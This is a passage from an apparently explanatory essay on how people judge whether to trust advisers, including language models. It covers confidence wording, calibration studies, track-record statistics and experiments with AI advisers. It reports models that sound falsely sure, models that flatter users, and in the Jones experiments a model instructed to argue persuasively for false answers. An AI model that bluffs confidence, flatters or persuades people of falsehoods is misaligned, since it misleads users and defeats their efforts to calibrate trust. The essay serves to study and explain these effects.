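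Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and they trusted longer explanations more even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Most of them couldn't have answered the multiple-choice questions unaided, so they had little to go on besides the explanation. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so people used to better performance might have overestimated the models. But this doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

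In another experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations in three lengths, each opening with language that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Participants trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident. When the researchers then matched the wording to the model's internal probability, people's trust came closer to the models' accuracy and they became better at picking out the wrong answers. So people make good use of a model's hedges when the hedges are informative. Here they were informative because the researchers had matched them to the internal probability, which users don't normally see.

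A model may sound sure by default because its developers trained it to. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, cite a 2025 study which found that *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during the second stage of training, often gave higher scores to confident answers whether or not they were correct. The confidence heuristic relies on people sounding sure in proportion to what they know, and this kind of training weakens that connection. The other safeguard is also missing, because a model doesn't lose its reputation or its job when it is found to be wrong.

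The speed of an answer doesn't help much either. People in Pulford's experiments tended to answer first when they had good evidence, but a model can write an invented date as quickly as a real one, and a delay may only mean that the server is busy. It isn't necessarily reassuring when a model works through the problem first. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models that reasoned before answering gave a higher probability to the option they chose, especially when it was wrong. In one case, the reasoning was logically coherent and still led to an incorrect option.

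### Asking a model for a number

A user can ask a model how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested how accurate such confidence figures are on six models that anyone can download, all versions of Llama 3.1 (2024), Qwen3 (2025) or Gemma 3 (2025). They used multiple-choice questions with four options and first looked at the probability each model assigned to each option. They grouped these probabilities into bands of ten percentage points and measured the gap between the average probability in each band and the share of options in that band that were correct.

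After only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, the average gap was between 4 and 10 points. The second stage, which makes a model helpful, also made its confidence less informative. In an ordinary chat format, the gap was then between 11 and 42 points, although the models answered slightly more questions correctly.

The models did much worse when the researchers asked them to state their confidence as a percentage. The researchers asked about each of the four options separately, and only one was correct, so a model that gave 100% for every option would be off by 75 points. In the chat format, the six models were off by 41 to 71 points. Users would normally ask only about the answer the model chose, which is right far more often than one time in four, so the gap they see should be smaller.

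Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own. They showed each model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as something the user had written. When the model gave its confidence as a percentage, it was on average 18 points higher for the answer presented as its own. When it chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high", the difference was equivalent to 27 points. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making models more confident in the user's answer. The models were also better calibrated about answers presented as the user's.

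This suggests checking an answer in a new conversation rather than asking "are you sure?" in the same one. The user can paste in the question and the answer as if the answer were her own, and ask how likely it is to be right. The model's estimate will probably still be too high, and the leading commercial models of late 2026 may behave differently from these six.

Asking "are you sure?" can also mislead. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured how often models stuck to an answer when asked to think again. On a task about logical fallacies, GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, changed 98% of its wrong answers and 83% of its right ones. A changed answer therefore had a likelihood ratio of 83/98, or about 0.85, which made it almost useless for judging whether the first answer was correct. Sticking to the answer had a ratio of 17/2, or 8.5, which is strong evidence that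 the answer was correct, but the model seldom did so. The wording of the request also had a large effect on how often the models changed their answers.

Newer research is not much more encouraging. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title after testing models that included GPT-4o, from 2024, and the more recent Gemma 4. The four leading 2025 models that Kalai and colleagues penalised for wrong answers also gave poor estimates of their chances of being right.

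Seeing a model's confidence as a number can also make users too sure of themselves. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions and then saw either a model's answer alone or its answer with a stated confidence. Both groups became more confident, especially those who also saw the model's confidence. Over several rounds, that group also began to give their own first answers faster. They may have thought less about them because they expected to see the model's answer next, though practice could also have made them quicker.

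Magnus argues that a chatbot's expressions of confidence are unrelated to the truth. This is a fair warning about its ordinary tone, but too strong a claim about every percentage it gives. Percentages are most useful for comparing answers. If a model gives 95% for one date and 60% for another, the second is probably the one to check first, even if neither figure is accurate. If it gives 95% for every answer, the percentages don't help with that choice.

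### Training models to express doubt

Developers might try training models to hedge when they are likely to be wrong. Yona and colleagues reviewed how well confidence scores separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 50%, and the published results for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 70% and 85%. Even at 85%, a model with a 25% error rate would have to withhold about 28% of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. To reach that error rate while withholding fewer than 5% of its correct answers, it would need about 95% on this measure, and they found no method that comes close for such questions.

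They therefore propose a more modest aim called *faithful uncertainty*, in which a model's wording reflects its own uncertainty. It should say "I am confident" when it would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" when it might well give a different one. The user still gets the doubtful answers, but is warned which ones they are. People expect something similar of an honest friend, who may be wrong but doesn't pretend to be surer than he is.

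Yona and colleagues say that models are still poor at expressing their confidence, but they see promise in special prompts, further training and methods that read a model's internal state. Models that reason at length before answering seem to express their confidence better, but some studies have found that they also hallucinate more. In 2025, researchers trained models to confess misbehaviour, which worked for deliberate violations of safety rules but not for hallucinations. Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can't report an error it has no internal sign of.

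Faithful hedging would still leave some errors unmarked. If a model gives the same wrong birthday every time someone asks, "I am confident" is an honest report of its state. Yona and colleagues call these errors honest mistakes and expect them to become rarer only as models acquire more knowledge.

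## Keeping a track record

To detect a source that is consistently and confidently wrong, a listener has to compare its answers with the truth and keep count, because careful listening alone won't expose it. She can ask questions whose answers she knows or will soon learn, note whether each reply was right, and sort the results by subject. She should then apply the results only to similar questions. For example, a friend who got nine of the last ten football questions right has earned some trust on the next one, but that record is no reason to trust the friend's advice about a rash.

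It helps to write down each answer before finding out whether it is right, because a listener who relies on memory may remember one spectacular mistake and forget a dozen dull, correct answers. Noting how sure the source sounded can show whether answers given with "definitely" are right more often than those given with "I think". The record also needs some questions with surprising answers, because a colleague who says every delivery will be on time would do well on a test that covered only days without delays.

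### What a short record can show

If the friend answers twenty football questions in a row correctly, it is tempting to conclude that he almost never gets them wrong. But someone with a 14% error rate has an 86% chance of getting each question right, and 0.86 multiplied by itself twenty times is about 0.05. He would have a perfect run of twenty about one time in twenty. By the usual convention, the run therefore rules out error rates above about 14% with 95% confidence, but nothing lower. After *n* right answers and no wrong ones, the highest error rate still compatible with the record is

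1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is roughly 3/*n* for long runs. Five right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of 45%, and ten with 26%. To get the limit below 5%, a listener needs 59 right answers without a mistake. To get it below 1%, she needs 299.

Mistakes are informative sooner. According to a rule that goes back to Laplace, a listener who starts out thinking that every level of accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely should afterwards expect

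accuracy = (right answers + 1) / (all answers + 2)

This puts the chance that his next answer is right at one in two before he has answered anything, and at one in six after four answers, all wrong. On a yes-or-no question, she should then lean towards the opposite of whatever he says.

But few people start with such an open mind. Someone who had already seen the friend get nine of ten answers right would have a record of nine out of fourteen after the same four mistakes, and the rule would give her 62.5%. A bad run should therefore lower trust in a stranger more than in an old friend.

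Sorting answers by subject also makes each figure less reliable, because it rests on fewer answers. Suppose the friend gets nine of ten football questions right and five of ten medical ones. The difference could be chance. If he were equally good at both subjects, his six mistakes would still fall at least this unevenly about one time in seven. Narrower subjects give more relevant figures but less reliable ones, so the listener might start with broad headings and divide them only where mistakes seem to cluster.

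### Judging an adviser without knowing the answers

Listeners often never learn who was right. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) studied how advisers acquire reputations. They asked people to guess the years of historical events, with help from advisers who gave a best guess and a range. Participants could tell good advisers from poor ones even when nobody told them the right year. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) list the explanations that Yaniv and Kleinberger considered. An adviser who says that the US Constitution was signed between 1100 and 2020 is admitting that he doesn't know, and one who says 1450 clearly doesn't know either. A guess of 1778 might help a listener who half remembers the right answer to recall it.

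Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that a good reputation is easily lost, and that people give others' opinions too little weight compared with their own. They call this underweighting *egocentric discounting*, and *Seeking advice* describes it as the most consistent finding in research on how people revise their judgements. It usually makes their judgements less accurate. If a listener guesses that the US Constitution was written in 1770 and an equally good adviser guesses 1800, their guesses are 17 and 13 years out, but the average, 1785, is only two years out.

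A source who answers only yes or no is much harder to judge, since the answer contains no range to check and no date that could be absurd. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) proposed that people then use their own confidence in place of the correct answer. If a listener is 95% sure that a shop is closed on Sundays and her adviser says it is open, he is probably wrong, and she can trust him a little less next time. She learns almost nothing about him from the disagreement if she was only guessing.

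The size of this effect depends on how good the listener is. If she is right with probability *a*, the adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, they will agree on a two-option question with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

A listener who is right 70% of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 80% of the time on 62% of questions, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 54%. She would need many questions to notice a gap of eight points. On questions where she is right 95% of the time, the figures are 77% and 59%, so the better adviser is much easier to spot. If she is guessing, she will agree with each of them half the time.

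In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and judged which held more. They then heard one of four recorded advisers and could change their answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. All four said "I'm sure" equally often, but in each pair one adviser was always right when she said it, while the other was no more likely to be right when she said it than when she didn't. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

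Participants relied more on advisers who were accurate and on those whose confidence tracked their accuracy, and hearing the feedback tone made no reliable difference. Among participants who never heard the tone, differences in rated trust fell just short of statistical significance, but they still moved their answers further towards those of the better advisers. This suggests that people can learn something about an adviser's quality without being shown the correct answers. However, participants had 100 encounters with each adviser, more than most people have before deciding whether to trust a colleague.

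### Advisers who share the listener's mistakes

The formula for agreement assumes that the listener and the adviser make mistakes independently. Two people who read the same newspaper will often be wrong about the same things, and each will then take the other's agreement as a sign of good judgement.

Pescetelli and Yeung tested this in a second experiment with 46 people, this time varying the advisers' accuracy separately from how often they agreed with the participant. One adviser was right only 60% of the time but agreed on 80% of trials, because she tended to repeat the participant's mistakes. A typical participant got seven out of ten judgements right. This adviser agreed with about 5.5 of those seven and 2.5 of the three he got wrong. When she agreed, he was right 5.5 times out of 8, or 69% of the time, slightly less than his usual 70%. Another adviser was right 80% of the time but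 agreed on only 60% of trials. When she agreed, the participant was right about 92% of the time.

Participants without feedback said they trusted the advisers who agreed with them, whether or not those advisers were accurate. Their answers were also somewhat sensitive to accuracy, so they may have picked up more than they could report. Even participants with feedback gave extra trust to advisers who agreed with them, although the feedback tone let them tell that agreement didn't make an adviser more accurate.

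In a third experiment, three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. But one agreed mostly when the participant was already confident, and another mostly when the participant was unsure, which is when support is more useful. Participants who got feedback trusted the second of these advisers most and the first least. Those without feedback trusted the first most, though her lead over the second was small enough to be chance.

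People's confidence is at least a rough guide to their accuracy in these judgements about dots, but it can be a much worse guide in economics. In *‘Identify the Expert’*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023) asked 600 people in England and Wales ten economics questions with two options each. After each answer, participants saw the replies of two computerised advisers. The "Expert" always gave the answer that academic economists agreed on. The "Populist" gave whichever answer had been most popular in a pilot study, which was right four times in ten. Participants knew how both advisers worked but not which was which. They then chose one to answer the questions for them, earning £3.15 if they picked the Expert and £1.05 if they picked the Populist.

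In the first of three groups of 200 people, only 32.5% picked the Expert, fewer than the 50% expected by chance. Of those who had agreed more with one adviser than the other, about 85% picked the one they had agreed with more.

The researchers then told a second group how many questions they had answered correctly, which was enough to solve the problem by logic. Since the Expert was always right, it must have agreed with a participant exactly as often as she was right. If she scored five and the two advisers had agreed with her five and seven times, the first was the Expert. Only 42% chose correctly. Pride doesn't seem to explain this, because in a third group, who were given the same puzzle with a stranger's answers, only 34% chose correctly.

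Relying on their own confidence would not have helped these participants. Almost half of them were, on average, more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Alysandratos and colleagues worked out which adviser each member of the first group should have chosen if his or her stated confidence had been accurate. By this method, only 57 of the 200 should have chosen the Expert, fewer than the 65 who did. People will often do better on other subjects, because these questions covered one where popular opinion is often wrong, and the Populist was built to match popular opinion. The result still shows that a listener can use agreement to choose an adviser on subjects she already knows well. Where most people are mistaken and she knows no more than they do, an adviser who keeps disagreeing with her may be the better choice.

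### Turning the page

People may also notice a source's mistakes and still trust it on other subjects. The novelist Michael Crichton called this *Gell-Mann amnesia*. *Gell-Mann amnesia and its opposite* (Cook, 2021) quotes his description of a reader who opens the newspaper to an article on a subject he knows well, as Crichton's friend Murray Gell-Mann knew physics and Crichton knew show business. The reader sees that the journalist has understood nothing and may even have reversed cause and effect, which Crichton calls a "wet streets cause rain" story. The reader is exasperated or amused, then turns the page and trusts the paper's reports on everything else.

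Crichton introduced the idea in a 2002 talk. According to The Mind Collection, he joked that he had named it after a famous physicist to make both himself and the effect seem more important. The effect is anecdotal, and nobody seems to have tested it directly. A test would have to show people a source's errors in a subject they know, then measure whether they trust that source less on a subject they don't.

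It is also unclear how often newspapers are as bad as Crichton says. A forum post, *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?*, compared press headlines about genetic research with the research itself and didn't find them inaccurate. One headline described the result better than the scientist's own title. The author concedes that this may be luck, since the press seldom covers subjects he or she knows.

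A reader who finds bad errors still has to decide how much less to trust the next page. Suppose she thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be careful, with 90% of its articles sound, or careless, with 50% sound. Two bad physics articles in a row are 25 times as likely from the careless paper. If the paper applies the same standards throughout, she should now expect about 52% of its foreign reports to be sound, down from 70%. But if each section has its own staff and standards, she can't judge the foreign reports by the physics articles. Most newspapers probably lie between these extremes, because their sections share some editors and habits. Similarly, the friend who always sounds sure may be wrong about medicine and still know about football. But his mistakes show that he will speak confidently about things he doesn't know, and he may do that on any subject.

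### Four experiments with AI advisers

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn from a language model's record. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability and said how sure they were. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered again. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, which was the test, it always argued against the participant's answer. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to say false things. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

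The table shows how many participants took the adviser's side on the fifth question. "Feedback" means they learned the right answer after each conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: model, on a question the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: the same | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
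| 3: model, against a correct answer the participant was sure of | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3: the same | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 3: bare hint instead of a conversation | Yes | 25% | | 6% |
| 3: the same | No | 19% | | 16% |
| 4: newer model, on a question the participant was sure about | Yes | 90% | 55% | |
| 4: human adviser, on the same kind of question | Yes | 51% | 45% | |

With feedback, the 123 students in the first experiment relied less on an adviser that had been wrong four times, but 61% still followed its advice. A listener who knows only that an adviser has been wrong four times out of four should expect it to be right one time in six. Some of these students may have trusted the adviser more because of good experiences with chatbots, like the listener who trusts an old friend in the earlier example. But those experiences would have to count for a lot to justify following the adviser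 so often.

The 128 students in the second experiment received no feedback, and the adviser's record made no difference. Because the two groups had taken part at different times, the researchers ran a third experiment with 420 students and decided at random who would get feedback. They also made persuasion harder. The fifth question was now the one that the student had answered correctly with most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Again, the adviser's record mattered only when students got feedback. With feedback, an adviser with a good record persuaded 67% of students and one with a bad record persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance.

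The 67% who gave up a correct answer may have reasoned quite well. Across the experiments, only 55% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were right. By Laplace's rule, an adviser who has been right four times out of four has an expected accuracy of five in six. Together, these figures give about an 80% chance that the adviser was right and the student wrong. The adviser misled them because the researchers had it give four true answers and then a false one. Still, four right answers are weak evidence of reliability, since someone answering by coin toss would get all four right one time in sixteen.

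Some students in the third experiment saw only a message telling them which answer was correct, instead of having a conversation. These messages persuaded 17% of people overall, compared with 42% for conversations. A good record made the messages more persuasive too, and the size of this effect did not differ significantly from that for conversations on the researchers' main measure. People may therefore have simply learned whether this adviser's answers tend to be right, without coming to trust it as they might a person.

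The fourth experiment involved 386 adults in the United States and compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Over all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. A good record helped the model a great deal but made no significant difference for the humans. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers often couldn't explain even a right answer convincingly. When arguing for a true answer, 35% of them said something false, such as that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. The model did so in 5% of its conversations.

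In the first conversation, the model persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Four right answers did not significantly raise the model's figure. Trust in the model started high, and feedback mainly gave people a reason to reduce it. This fits Yaniv and Kleinberger's observation that reputations are easily lost, although participants trusted the model before it had a track record.

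### Noticing errors without learning from them

Participants without feedback were somewhat sensitive to falsehood. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the model persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a false answer. But the people who had resisted its false answers were no more sceptical of it in the fifth conversation. This is the closest evidence here to Gell-Mann amnesia, though the subject never changed. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

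People resisted falsehoods only on questions where they were already confident. Combining the experiments, the researchers estimate that when participants were 90% sure of their first answer, the model was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. When they were 50% sure, the estimated difference was only about one point. Participants who said they knew more about physics or probability were more accurate but no harder to persuade. Those who liked thinking hard about problems were somewhat harder to persuade.

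Participants also couldn't tell why the adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, they rated how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were honest errors, and how likely it was that the adviser had instructions to mislead them. For the adviser that was always wrong, the average ratings were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. It did have instructions to mislead, but a track record is a poor way to detect this, because four honest mistakes and four deliberate falsehoods produce the same tally. The difference matters for the fifth question, because an adviser that makes honest mistakes may do better if the question is easier, but one with instructions to mislead will not.

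These experiments exaggerate some dangers. Real models usually make mistakes without any instruction to deceive, and they don't switch sides after four questions. The students had no money at stake, and the researchers had chosen puzzles that people found hard and liked to discuss. All five conversations took place in one session, whereas people may use the same model for months. The fourth experiment, which used older and more varied adults, didn't include an adviser that was always wrong or a group without feedback. The main result is still plausible, because people who never find out the answers have little to learn from. But these percentages don't show how much people defer to a model in everyday use.

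### Keeping a record of a model

It usually makes sense to sort a friend's answers by subject, because someone who knows one treaty well probably knows others. A model, though, could get twenty capitals right and then invent the birthday of a minor politician from one of those countries. A user should therefore sort a model's answers by subject, by how obscure the question was, and by whether the model searched for the answer.

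She also needs to note which version of the model she was using. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before the fourth experiment, so Jones and colleagues had to switch to GPT-5. On comparable questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 never gave up a false position it had instructions to defend, while GPT-4.5 did so 4.6% of the time. If a company made such a change without telling her, she might not notice, and her notes would then describe a model she no longer uses.

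The hardest problem is that people mostly ask a model about things they don't know, so they can't tell whether its answers are right. Jones and colleagues add that people may learn the truth too late, as with financial advice, or find it hard to interpret. Someone who follows a model's advice on a job application and gets no interview won't know whether the advice was bad. A user who tests the model only on subjects she knows may, like Magnus, be testing it where it does best.

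A model is easier to test than a friend, because it can answer 59 questions in minutes and few friends would agree to answer that many. Many people also use the same model, so a user can learn from their experience and from published tests if the questions resemble hers and the version is the same.

Users' self-reports suggest that few of them have a reliable record. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland or Austria, in the winter of 2024–25. About two-thirds of those who used language models said they had come across a hallucination. Asked how such experiences had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small decrease and 31% a large one. Some of those who reported a large decrease lost their trust only when they saw the survey's example of a hallucination.

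Thirty-eight percent said they always verified a model's answers, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. The 38% figure is probably too high. Some people who claimed to check everything also admitted to accepting the model's summaries without question, and Ryser and colleagues cite a global study in which 66% of employees relied on a model's output without checking it.

One participant said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but lowered the figure to 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Higher stakes are a good reason to check an answer more carefully, but they don't change how likely it is to be true. A person who records her trust this way will confuse how much an error matters with how often the model is right.

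Another participant checked answers only if they seemed wrong or unclear. This saves time but makes the model look more accurate than it is. If 20 of a model's 100 answers are false and only five of those look odd, someone who checks the odd ones will find five errors and may conclude that the model is right 95% of the time. To get a fair estimate, she would have to pick some answers at random, before judging how plausible they look, and check those. If she checked one answer in ten this way, she would need to ask about 590 questions to collect 59 checks, and the company might well have replaced the model by then.

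## Judging the content, the style and the explanation

Listeners often have to decide whether to trust a source they have just met, with no track record to go on. They then have to judge the answer itself by what it claims, how it is worded and what reasons come with it. *Whom to trust?* argues for looking at the claim rather than the source's label, since the word "expert" can be as misleading as anything the expert says. For example, tech entrepreneurs talk about international politics, and politicians recommend dubious treatments. Instead of relying on the label, listeners can compare what a source says with what they already know.

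### What a surprising claim does to trust

Suppose a new colleague says that the office building used to be a cinema. Before he spoke, the listener thought there was a 5% chance of this. She thinks there is an 80% chance that he is a good source, who is right 95% of the time, and a 20% chance that he is guessing and is right half the time. The table shows how often he would make such a claim on 1,000 occasions like this one.

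| | Claim true | Claim false | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He is a good source | 38 | 38 | 76 |
| He is guessing | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 43 | 133 | 176 |

He makes the claim in 176 cases, and it is true in 43 of them, so she should now be about 24% confident that the building was a cinema, almost five times as confident as before. He is a good source in 76 of the 176 cases, so her confidence in him should fall from 80% to about 43%.

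This is a softened version of a model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) set out and tested the original in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. In the original, a reliable source is always right. With the same starting figures, the claim's probability would rise to 32% and trust in the colleague would fall to 29%. Trust would fall because a reliable source can't make a false claim, so if the claim is probably false, the colleague is probably guessing.

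Expected claims have the opposite effect, but a smaller one. If the colleague said something she already thought 95% likely, her trust in him would rise from 80% to 88%. Even this rise may be too large, because the model assumes that an unreliable source picks his claims at random. A bluffer who picks whatever sounds plausible will say expected things about as often as an expert does, so hearing them shouldn't raise her trust much.

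Olsson and Angere have a related model in which a source can fall anywhere between always right and always wrong. A source that is almost always wrong is *anti-reliable*, like the liar whose yes-or-no answers a listener could reverse. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the least reliable source only guesses, so a listener should ignore him.

Collins and colleagues used short texts on six topics to test how a source affects belief in a claim and how a claim affects trust in its source. In one text, Michael, who was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, recommended either drinking plenty or taking Valium for a severe cough. In the first experiment, 99 people rated how convincing each claim was from 0 to 10, first without a source and then with one. A reliable source raised the rating by about 1.8 points, and an unreliable one lowered it by about 0.7. Another 131 people rated the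 source before and after reading the claim. Expected claims raised the source's perceived reliability by about 0.45 points, and unexpected ones lowered it by about 1.1.

Most of these results held up in a repeat with 79 people for each half, but the drop in trust after an unexpected claim shrank to 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from no change. People therefore seem to judge claim and source together, though it is less certain how much an unexpected claim lowers trust in its source.

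Participants rated claims lower after learning that they came from unreliable sources. Collins and colleagues take this as a sign that people treat such sources as anti-reliable, so that a source's making a claim counts as evidence against it. Treating sources this way would usually be a mistake, since a drug addict isn't especially likely to be wrong about coughs. But participants first saw each claim without a source, and may have assumed that it came from someone sensible. Learning that the source was unreliable would then remove some support for the claim without counting against it.

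### When the listener is the one who is wrong

The same calculation can lead a listener to dismiss someone who is right. Suppose she learned history from a book full of myths and then meets a historian, starting with the same 80% trust as before. He tells her that Viking helmets had no horns, that Napoleon was of about average height and that educated people in medieval Europe knew the earth was round. All three statements are true, but she had given each a 5% chance.

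Her trust in him falls to 43% after the first statement, 13% after the second and 3% after the third, which leaves her 97% sure that he is guessing. Her belief in the first statement rises to 24%, then drops as she loses trust in him. By the end she gives each statement about a 6% chance, close to the 5% she gave it before they met. Her arithmetic is correct, but that initial 5% caused the problem.

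The calculation also treats her three beliefs as unrelated, though they all came from one book. If she had considered that the book might be bad, his first correction would have made the second more believable. So when a source contradicts her several times on one subject, she should ask where her opinions on it came from.

A less extreme initial opinion makes a large difference. If she had given the first statement a 30% chance instead of 5%, hearing it would have raised her belief to 72% and lowered her trust in the historian only from 80% to 72%. A listener should therefore be slow to call a statement 5% likely just because she has never heard of it. Not having heard of something is weak evidence against it when she has hardly read about the subject, but much stronger evidence when it concerns the street she lives on.

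Groups can make this mistake about each other. Collins and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which Republicans and Democrats each take the other side's evidence as a sign that the opposite is true, so every new argument pushes them further apart. Simulations based on Olsson and Angere's model typically end with the population split in this way.

### Nonsense that sounds deep

A claim has to be clear before anyone can find it surprising. In a 2015 paper, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues studied unclear sentences. They gave people ten grammatical sentences that a program had assembled at random from abstract buzzwords. People read that "profound" means "of deep meaning; of great and broadly inclusive significance", then rated how profound each sentence was from 1 to 5. *The Relationship between Bullshit Receptivity and Willingness to Share Misinformation*, which used the same scale,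 gives "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" as an example sentence.

Nobody meant anything by these sentences, so any depth comes from the reader. *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound*, a study that used the scale, found an average rating of 2.66, between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound". G. A. Cohen's test of adding a "not" works well on them, since "Hidden meaning does not transform unparalleled abstract beauty" is no more or less plausible than the original.

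*Culture as a Moderator of Epistemically Suspect Beliefs* reports that people who give these sentences high ratings tend to think less analytically and to hold more pseudoscientific and other dubious beliefs, though most of the evidence on analytical thinking comes from Western samples. These people may just be generous with high ratings, rather than unable to tell nonsense from sense. In *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound*, participants also rated plain sentences such as "A wet person does not fear the rain". Ratings of the plain sentences averaged 3.16, and people who rated them highly tended to rate the nonsense highly too (a correlation of 0.52).

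*Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior* therefore separates *receptivity*, how meaningful someone finds nonsense, from *sensitivity*, how well they tell it from real wisdom. Suppose one reader rates nonsense 4 and real wisdom 4.5, while another rates them 2 and 2.5. The first is far more receptive, but the two are equally sensitive. The same distinction separates trusting too much overall from being unable to pick out the errors. Pennycook and colleagues measured sensitivity in two of their four studies. Higher sensitivity went with lower belief in the paranormal, but the results were less conclusive than those for receptivity.

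These experiments show that grammar and an impressive vocabulary can lead people to give some credit to a meaningless sentence. They are less informative about a friend who always sounds sure, because his claims usually have a clear meaning, and even a false date for a treaty easily passes Cohen's test.

### Fluent answers

Magnus argues that a language model's fluency is no sign of expertise, but people may still give the model credit for writing well. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes an experiment in which users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The equal ratings don't prove that users missed the errors, since they may have marked the eloquent system down for some errors and the other down by a similar amount for being curt. Either way, the ratings wouldn't help anyone choose the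 more accurate system. A friendly manner has a similar effect. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people trust a more conversational chatbot more, even when it is wrong.

Deliberately looking for errors protects people only partly. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several unnamed models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed wrong answers. They also confused qualities they were supposed to judge separately, such as correctness, relevance and consistency, so they could judge an answer correct because it was relevant and consistent. Much of this evidence is qualitative, but the pattern is plausible.

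### Explanations that come with every answer

An explanation should be harder to fake than a tone of voice. A friend who says the museum opens on Mondays because he walks past it every Monday is telling you how he knows. If he were guessing, he would have to make up the walk. People who don't know something often struggle to explain it, but people who do know may also explain it badly, as the human advisers did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

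In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help people spot its errors. They used hard mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of which were right, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

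There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers. Another also saw the *reasoning trace*, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. A third saw a summary of that text, which is closer to what the leading companies show their users. The last two groups saw explanations that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. One group's explanations argued that the answer was right, and the other's gave arguments for and against it.

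| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, explanations slightly reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong. That share was about 47% when people saw no explanation and between 41% and 44% when they saw one of any kind. The one-sided argument went with the highest acceptance of wrong answers, but it raised that acceptance by only about 4 points, compared with about 14 points for right answers. The reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided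 arguments persuade people without informing them.

Each group also judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven points, like the one between no explanation and arguments on both sides, could easily be chance. The clearest result is that every group judged poorly. The best two groups judged 60% of the answers correctly, when guessing would have scored 50%.

As with spotting lies, judgement this weak is a poor reason to overrule a good source. If a model were right 90% of the time and people accepted its answers at the same rates as the group that saw arguments on both sides, they would make about 34 mistakes per 100 answers, compared with 10 if they accepted every answer. People who knew the model was usually right would presumably reject fewer of its answers, though.

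The helpfulness ratings are more worrying. After each question, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 57% of the reasoning traces. Yet DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided arguments for answers it hadn't produced, so the arguments couldn't describe how those answers were reached. Participants also judged answers less accurately when they found a reasoning trace helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found the trace unhelpful.

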